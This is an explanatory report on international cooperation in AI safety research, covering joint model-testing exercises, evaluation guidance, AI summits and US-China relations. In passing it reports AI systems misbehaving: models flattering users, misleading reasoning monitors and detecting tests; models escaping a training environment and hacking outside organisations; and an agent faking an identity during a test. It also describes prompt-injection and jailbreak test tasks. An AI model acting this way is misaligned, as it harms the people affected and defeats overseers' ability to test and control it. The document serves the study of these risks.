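# International cooperation on AI safety research, and China's part in it

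## What is international cooperation on AI safety research, and why is it difficult?

International cooperation on AI safety research is joint work by governments, companies and scientists in different countries to find out how AI models can cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the present effort began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. It acknowledged that advanced AI could do serious harm and that countries should cooperate to limit it, according to *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*.

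Countries have found it easier to sign joint statements on AI safety than to do research together. Useful safety research requires direct access to models and candid information about what they can do, and rivals guard both. Close technical work has therefore developed mainly among countries that already trust each other. The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, share much less with each other.

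### What safety research covers

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it can find and exploit a security hole in software. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from causing or assisting harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Alignment research works on how the model itself behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Monitoring means watching a running system and stepping in when something goes wrong.

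All four have serious gaps. Developers commonly align a model by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained this way sometimes flatter the user instead of correcting a mistake. Monitors can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitors. When the testing organisation Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

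Research of this kind differs from regulation, which sets rules that developers must follow. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. Research also differs from arms control, in which states promise each other not to build or use something. The nearest AI example is the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Research creates no obligations, and the Singapore Consensus explicitly excludes policy from its scope. But a rule that requires developers to test for a danger is only as good as the available tests, so regulators and treaty negotiators both benefit from better safety research.

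### Who takes part, and where the leading models come from

Competition at the frontier of AI is largely among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). In China, dozens of firms can build competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance. The leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers, while Chinese firms are a major source of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

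*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The method excludes unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories themselves may differ. Still, an arrangement without China would leave out Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the strongest model that anyone can download.

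The main participants on the government side are AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which has ten members and does not include China. China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a grouping of Chinese institutions. Singapore, also a Network member, hosts a yearly scientific exchange that includes researchers from China and the West. The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI.

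Companies supply the models and do much of the research. Universities and think tanks run dialogues, known as Track 2, in which experts talk without government authority. Track 1 means talks between governments, and Track 1.5 mixes the two.

### Five forms of cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties agree on goals and pursue them independently, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. It is useful to divide cooperation more finely, by how much each participant has to share with the others.

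The least demanding form of cooperation is exchanging findings. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, which synthesises published evidence and does not recommend policies. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

Agreeing on test methods requires more of institutes, because they have to settle on how to do the work. In 2026 the Network completed its first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make two evaluations comparable, and capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. Two institutes that put different amounts of effort into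 elicitation can reach different conclusions about the same model.

Countries can also test the same model together. In July 2025 the Network published the results of its third joint exercise, on AI agents (programs that plan, use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision). Participants came from nine members, including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

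A government goes further when it accepts foreign testing of a model its companies have not yet released. In 2024, for example, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

The most demanding form of cooperation is verifying each other's promises, and the working precedents come from the Cold War and its aftermath rather than from AI. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for checking nuclear commitments, which helped advance arms control agreements. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, to limit what inspectors could see beyond what the treaty allowed. AI researchers want something comparable. The Singapore Consensus's research directions include hardware that would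 let companies or even states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information.

### Why states might share

One reason for countries to cooperate is that AI systems developed in one country can cause harm in others. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) describes this incident and others from the same summer. Anthropic's models compromised three outside organisations, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended scope of their tests. Welch also cites a case in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. That September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the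 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Open-weight models make borders matter even less. A developer cannot recall the weights after release. Platforms can take a model down, but copies remain, and a user with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The American and Chinese governments therefore each have a direct interest in how carefully the other country's companies test models before release. One purpose of the US-China AI dialogue is to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to a US account of talks in May 2026 quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

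Using a safety finding also doesn't use it up, so one laboratory can apply it without leaving less for others. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, cites evidence that removing harmful material from training data can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. Developers in any country can apply that finding. The Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, calls such topics "areas of mutual interest" and compares them to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but work together on safety information and standards. There is also a military precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing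 weapons secrets, and a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans as well.

### Why they hold back

The aviation comparison holds only in part. Much of what is known about AI safety also helps developers get more out of a model, whereas knowing why a rudder jammed does not help a competitor build a faster aircraft. The clearest example is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators found this instruction valuable for their tests, and that developers of some reasoning models have since built it into their products. A tester who explains how to reach a model's upper limit may therefore also be showing competitors how to improve their own models.

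Findings can also reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. A study of whether a model could attack a country's power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid. Even friendly institutes limit what they share with each other. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency in evaluations but makes an exception for sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

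Some safety work, such as training on human feedback, makes a model more useful as well as better behaved. A government might object to cooperating on such work because it advances dangerous capabilities everywhere, or because it helps a rival catch up. The second objection matters most to whichever country is ahead. Joint projects also risk sabotage, since a partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides later rely on.

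Finally, each side doubts that the other will reciprocate. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that trust is low in both capitals, that past talks turned into airings of grievances, and that Chinese state media accuse Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that, more generally, a country can free-ride on what others spend on safety, and an election can bring in leaders who drop their predecessors' commitments.

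### When sharing is worthwhile for both

A small model shows the conflict. Suppose states A and B each hold one safety finding. Each state gains *b* from receiving the other's finding. It loses *c* by sharing its own, because it gives something away, but it also gains *s*, because a safer neighbour is less likely to cause an accident that spreads. The table gives A's payoff for the illustrative values *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, and B's payoffs mirror it.

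| What the two states do | A's payoff | Small shared danger (*s* = 1) | Large shared danger (*s* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | *b* + *s* − *c* | 2 | 4 |
| A shares, B withholds | *s* − *c* | −1 | 1 |
| A withholds, B shares | *b* | 3 | 3 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the shared danger is small, A does better by withholding its finding, whether or not B shares. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 0 when both could have had 2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the danger is large, A does better by sharing even if B gives nothing back, which is roughly the logic of the permissive action links case. Each side gains by sharing, even without reciprocity, if *s* is greater than *c*. If *c* is greater than *b* + *s*, the finding is too sensitive to trade at all. Cooperation is hard when *c* lies between *s* and *b* + *s*.

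Some work, such as a common testing standard, brings its full benefit only when both sides take part. If joint participation adds 2 to the "both share" outcome in the small-danger column, that outcome is worth 4, and A now wants to share if B does. This is a Stag Hunt, where the obstacle is doubt about whether the other side will share rather than a temptation to cheat. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses such games to test AI models, likewise treats capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt.

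Repetition also makes cooperation easier. If B would stop sharing for good after one betrayal, then even in the original Prisoner's Dilemma A gains by continuing to share, as long as A values each next round at least a third as much as the current one (the general threshold is (*c* − *s*)/*b*). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result for rival firms, in which the threat of racing later can give them a reason to hold back now. In the same model, however, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can. Punishment also requires detection, and a state cannot easily tell that its rival has withheld a finding, which is one reason verification attracts so much interest.

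How large *c* looks depends on what a government believes about the race. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that takes this literally would see almost any help to a rival as too great a loss. By contrast, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most cognitive work as well as people) increases the dangers to the racers themselves, so states that understood this would find cooperation in their interest. That argument relies on the paper's own estimates of the payoffs, and a government with a different view of the danger would choose different ones. Cooperation may not require agreement on these estimates, though. The long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has lasted through periods of high tension, which Brookings' *From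 Geneva* (2026) attributes to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

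## How do government institutes test AI models together?

Governments test AI models together mainly through the Network. Between November 2024 and July 2025 its members published three joint tests. They were less interested in how well the models did than in why institutes that test the same model get different results. In July 2026 they published guidance for other evaluators based on that work.

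### How the Network began, and why it dropped "safety"

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Their institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. They planned to work on risks from synthetic content, tests of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and risk assessment for advanced AI, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Membership has not changed since the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

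China is not on the list, although it had attended the Bletchley summit a year earlier, as Silicon UK noted in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. The founding governments do not appear to have given a public reason. Signing the Seoul statement made a country a candidate but did not guarantee it a place. Italy and Germany had signed and were possible members until the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Some outside analysts still treated Chinese membership as an open question, and IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) has a section on it.

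It was also unclear which Chinese body the Network could have invited. Elmgren and Guest raised that question in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* in the week of the launch. Li and Li (2024) argued in *Can't leave China out of AI*, in the state-run China Daily, that Beijing should help set global norms because of its importance in AI.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the Network's present name. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Some institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. By July 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute had become CAISI. The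 institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia still have "safety" in their names.

For the United States, the new name fits a new mandate. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's February 2026 statement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, describes CAISI's aim in the Network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The word "safety" does not appear in it. According to TIME, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had told the San Francisco meeting that it wasn't smart to advance AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences.

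The 2026 statement doesn't explain the original membership, which was settled earlier. But Chinese membership is hard to imagine while Washington holds that view. CAISI tests Chinese models on its own, outside the Network. The new name probably affected the technical work less, because that work had been about measurement from the start.

### The first test: three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions to catch models that make things up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, says the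 institutes accepted that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, because they mainly wanted to practise testing together.

On SQuAD, the institutes followed the same broad strategy but wrote their own prompts. The British institute gave basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent more time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The same model's scores differed by more than nine points, though no institute had made a mistake. The American score is probably closer to the best the model can do, and the British score to what it does without much help.

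The GSM8K scores also disagreed at first, for reasons the institutes found only after they shared their code and output logs.

Only the American institute ran the multilingual benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and gave them a central role in the next exercise.

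### The second test: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, published in February 2025. It tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

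Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A language model, called the judge model, then marked each answer as acceptable or not. People fluent in each language reviewed the marks, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the judge model.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results without identifying which model was which. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of those prompts. On privacy, however, scores were lower in English than in other languages, by as much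 as 14 points for one model.

Those scores describe models from 2024 and are now of historical interest, but the findings about grading are still relevant. The judge model's grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man at a given address could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended legal advice but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

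Translation also changed what some questions tested. One prompt dealt with copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers, who handled the Cantonese tests, pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a refusal would have been needlessly cautious there even if it would be correct in another country.

A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity. Britain ran a public benchmark called Cybench and a private one that France supplied, while Japan and South Korea provided translations. The United States contributed analysis to this part, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). However, Vij and colleagues do not list the United States among the participants in the language tests, and the Australian Department of Industry,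 Science and Resources does not list it among the contributors in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

### The third test: agents

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the tester has to supply tools, such as a mailbox or a payment service, and then judge everything the agent does with them. The Network's third exercise dealt with this problem.

The United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the Network's nine other members as participants, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also omits the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, but this may be the size of the Network. The only American contribution on record is indirect,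 in that the testers used CAISI's published code to run Cybench.

Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, though Kenya wrote ten of its own on fraud. They translated the tasks and 132 simulated tools into eight languages. In some tasks, the user asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In the rest, the user had overlooked a risk, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post.

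To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful tasks, ignore the hidden instructions and handle the innocent requests without causing harm. On average across the languages, the larger, closed model passed 46% of the time and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. An agent also failed if it couldn't carry out an innocent task, so a low pass rate can reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behavior. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Each model also ran only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

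Judge models did worse at grading agents than at grading chatbots. The two judges disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. Some agents also detected that their environment was artificial. One created a fake identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and wrote that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

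Britain's institute led the cybersecurity tests, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark, which proved much easier. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

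The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, and ten attempts gave little more certainty than five. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes because the model was using tokens without getting closer to a solution. The models also ran into software bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

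Later results cast doubt on the finding about tokens. UK AISI warned at the time that it might not hold for more capable models, and the Network's 2026 guidance cites later UK AISI work in which larger token budgets led to higher success rates on cyber tasks. The published accounts also disagree about one result. Seah and colleagues report that Model E performed worse as its temperature (the setting for how random its output is) went up, while UK AISI's summary attributes the decline to Model F, so one account probably has the labels swapped.

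### The 2026 guidance, step by step

After San Diego, the members published the points they agreed on and the questions still open, both given in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, share enough detail for others to repeat the work, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to a model, or which findings to keep secret.

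The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science then released its full guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It deals mainly with automated tests of what a model can do, using existing benchmarks.

Evaluators should begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. For example, the ability to answer graduate-level science questions is specific enough to test, but "scientific ability" is too vague. A specific objective also limits what evaluators can claim afterwards.

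Next, evaluators look for a benchmark that measures what they want to test. They should read some of the questions, check how answers are graded, and avoid benchmarks on which all the strong models already score near the maximum. They should also consider whether the model saw the questions in training, since a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is.

**Comparable settings.** Grading should always be the same for every model in a comparison, but the conditions under which the models answer depend on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing how well a particular prompt works on different models has to keep it constant. Finding out the most that each model can do may require different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.

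**Elicitation.** If evaluators keep adjusting prompts to raise the score on the test questions, the final score partly reflects how long they kept trying. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With a 200-question benchmark, an evaluator might use 4 questions to explore, use 150 to tune the prompts and settings, and save 46 for the final score.

Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. A score of 80% on 46 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is too wide to separate most competing models. The guidance gives its percentages as a rule of thumb, and with a large benchmark an evaluator can reserve many more questions for the final score.

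Evaluators should run each question several times and explain how they combined the attempts, because the method can greatly change the score. Suppose a model solves a type of task one time in five. Its expected score is 20% if evaluators average its attempts, but 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if they count any success in ten independent attempts. If a model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades.

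Evaluators should keep full records of what the model and the judge received and wrote, along with the model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code and all the settings. Reading these records can reveal problems that don't show up in an average score. For example, the model may have looked up the answers online or noticed that it was being tested, or the hosting company may have been running a degraded version.

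The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). These are large gaps, since the leading models now do much of their work as agents. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI.

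### One model, two scores

The maths results from the first joint test show how institutes would use the guidance to settle a disagreement. Singapore's institute initially found that Llama 3.1 solved 89.9% of the GSM8K problems, while the American institute found 96.4%.

The gap of 6.5 percentage points was too large to be explained by chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of each score is below one point, and the gap is more than six times the combined standard error. The cause therefore had to be in the testing. Both institutes had the same objective, gave the model the same eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the remaining possible causes were the settings and the grading.

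The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the logs to trace the difference to the token limits and to how the software picked out the final answer from the model's text. Both can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability at maths. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer, and one that gives the right answer in an unexpected format may get no credit for it.

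Under the 2026 guidance, the two problems need different remedies. Picking out the answer is part of grading, which has to be the same for everyone, so the institutes would agree on one rule and apply it to the answers they had already saved, without running the model again. The token limit affects how the model produces its answers, so the right limit depends on the purpose of the test. To measure mathematical ability, the institutes would use the tuning questions to find a limit high enough not to cut answers short, then run the final set again. To measure what the model could do with a fixed number of tokens, they could keep the lower limit, as long as they reported it with the score.

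Once the institutes had fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American one. Britain's was 94.8%. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between Britain and the United States is about two standard errors. It could be due to chance or to the worked examples, since only the American and Singaporean institutes are known to have used the same set. The sensible course here is to publish both scores with their uncertainty.

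### Tests between two institutes

Singapore and South Korea have since tried a harder kind of joint testing, which Singapore AISI announced in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Each institute designed six everyday tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund, in which an agent could leak sensitive data with no attacker involved. Both then tested the same three models on all twelve tasks. They shared the grading criteria and the judge model but built their testing software independently.

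*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table shows how often each model completed a task with no errors and no leaks.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
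| B (closed) | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C (open-weight) | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the scores are close, but Model B's scores on Singapore's tasks differ by 23 points between the two countries. Its safety was nearly perfect in both, so the gap comes from how often it did the job correctly. The judge model probably didn't cause the gap, because human reviewers agreed with it on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. The testing software is a more likely cause. In Singapore's version the agent talked directly to a simulated user, whereas in Korea's it had to call a tool to ask a question. Korea also used some live online services where Singapore used imitations. Baek and colleagues do not determine which of these differences mattered.

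The institutes disagreed about which model was best at Korea's tasks. Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, while Model A met the most in Korea's. A company choosing between the two models could have received different advice from each institute. These institutes were friendly and had designed the tasks and reviewed the results together. Rival countries that did not share logs would have much more trouble working out why their results differed.

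The British and American institutes also work together directly. They have written a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the Network's guidance cites.

### What evaluators keep from each other

Sharing logs solved the GSM8K puzzle, but logs from a test of hacking or weapons knowledge could be dangerous if malicious people obtained them. Canada's institute proposes that evaluators decide how much to disclose according to the audience. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes three levels of disclosure.

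The public should learn a test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, any conflicts of interest and the uncertainty in the results. A model that scores 83 out of 100, for example, could have a true success rate anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a competing model that scores 87 is not clearly better. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive more sensitive material, including methods for jailbreaking a model, under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

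Canada's institute would share the contents of the most dangerous test questions only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. Others would get a description of how the evaluators built and checked the test, perhaps with a few invented examples. Even harmless questions may need protection, because published ones can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on the test without being more capable. The institute suggests keeping a large part of each test set private and considers the Network's members suitable to hold it. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

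These are one member's proposals and do not bind the others. In practice, members have shared some sensitive material with each other. France, for example, supplied its private cybersecurity benchmark for Britain to run. They have shared less with the public. The members agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but the reports on the third joint test and on the Singapore-Korea test do not name the models, so an outsider cannot repeat those tests exactly.

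The proposal would also put Chinese institutes at a disadvantage. They are outside the Network, so they would see only public information unless a member chose to trust them individually.

### Whether institutes can get the models

An institute can use better methods only if it has access to the model. The Network's guidance assumes that the evaluator already has access, but most members have no known power to demand it. Every model the Network has named in its joint tests was open-weight, and Singapore and South Korea used models already available online. An institute can learn a lot from a released model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release, as the British and American institutes did with OpenAI's o1.

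The European Union is a partial exception, because Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. The Network does not extend this power to its other members.

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier AI companies voluntarily offered more access, calling for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed this and set conditions. Evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the companies, keep full control of what they publish, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. The letter is a request about independent organisations in general, so it gives government institutes no new rights.

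Access would not solve every problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results of access arrangements are useful. The question is fair because the three institutes in the first joint exercise tested the same model and still reached different scores.

The lack of legal power matters most for models that companies have not released. Network members can test an unreleased American model only if the company chooses to give them access. They can download and test Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission, but by then it is too late to stop the model's release.

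## What have the AI summits, scientific reports and the United Nations produced?

Like the Network, the larger international forums on AI cannot make a company hand over a model. Since 2023 governments have held four AI summits, backed a yearly scientific report and created two United Nations bodies. Almost nothing they have agreed in these forums is binding, but the work has produced much published evidence and several institutions that still operate. China has taken part in most of this work, and in 2026 it launched its own organisation.

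### Four summits and a change of subject

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | US | UK | China | Main result for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | First safety institutes and a mandate for a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Basis for the Network, and company safety frameworks |
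| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | No | No | Yes | First full scientific report, published just beforehand |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary plans to pool research capacity |

The Bletchley summit was about the risks of frontier models, and its declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the time of the meeting, and the countries present asked for a report on the state of the science. A smaller group also agreed with leading companies that governments should take part in testing models before release. China had joined the declaration but was not in this group, so it had no part in the testing from the start.

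The leaders' declaration from Seoul put innovation and inclusion alongside safety, and the statement of intent that led to the Network accompanied it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement agreeing to work on thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the ministers' session but signed neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level, and not to develop or release a model if it could not. The commitments are voluntary, but they are more demanding of developers than any other summit document.

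France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and public-interest applications. The declaration's signatories, who included China, India and the African Union, endorsed safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the summits, declined to sign. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

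India's AI Impact Summit went further in the same direction. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. That description was soon out of date, because five months later unreleased OpenAI models breached Hugging Face during testing. The New Delhi Declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI foundational but contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out. Fortune (2026) found the week strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

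The New Delhi declaration brought the United States and Britain back. *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (ThePrint, 2026) lists both as signatories alongside China. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, raising the total to 91 countries and organisations. The United States probably found this text easier to accept than the Paris one because it asked for little and emphasised the spread of AI, which the Trump administration also promotes.

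Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations, and the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss want to emphasize participation by developing countries and closer links between rule-making, science and practical use. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the date, he spoke for about 40 countries that were concerned about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. These dangers are real, but they differ from the catastrophic harm that worried governments at Bletchley.

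The change came partly from the hosts, who chose the themes, and partly from which countries attended. Most of the countries that signed in New Delhi have no frontier developer of their own, and for them the more pressing question is whether they will get to use the technology at all.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has kept to the original subject. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition followed in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

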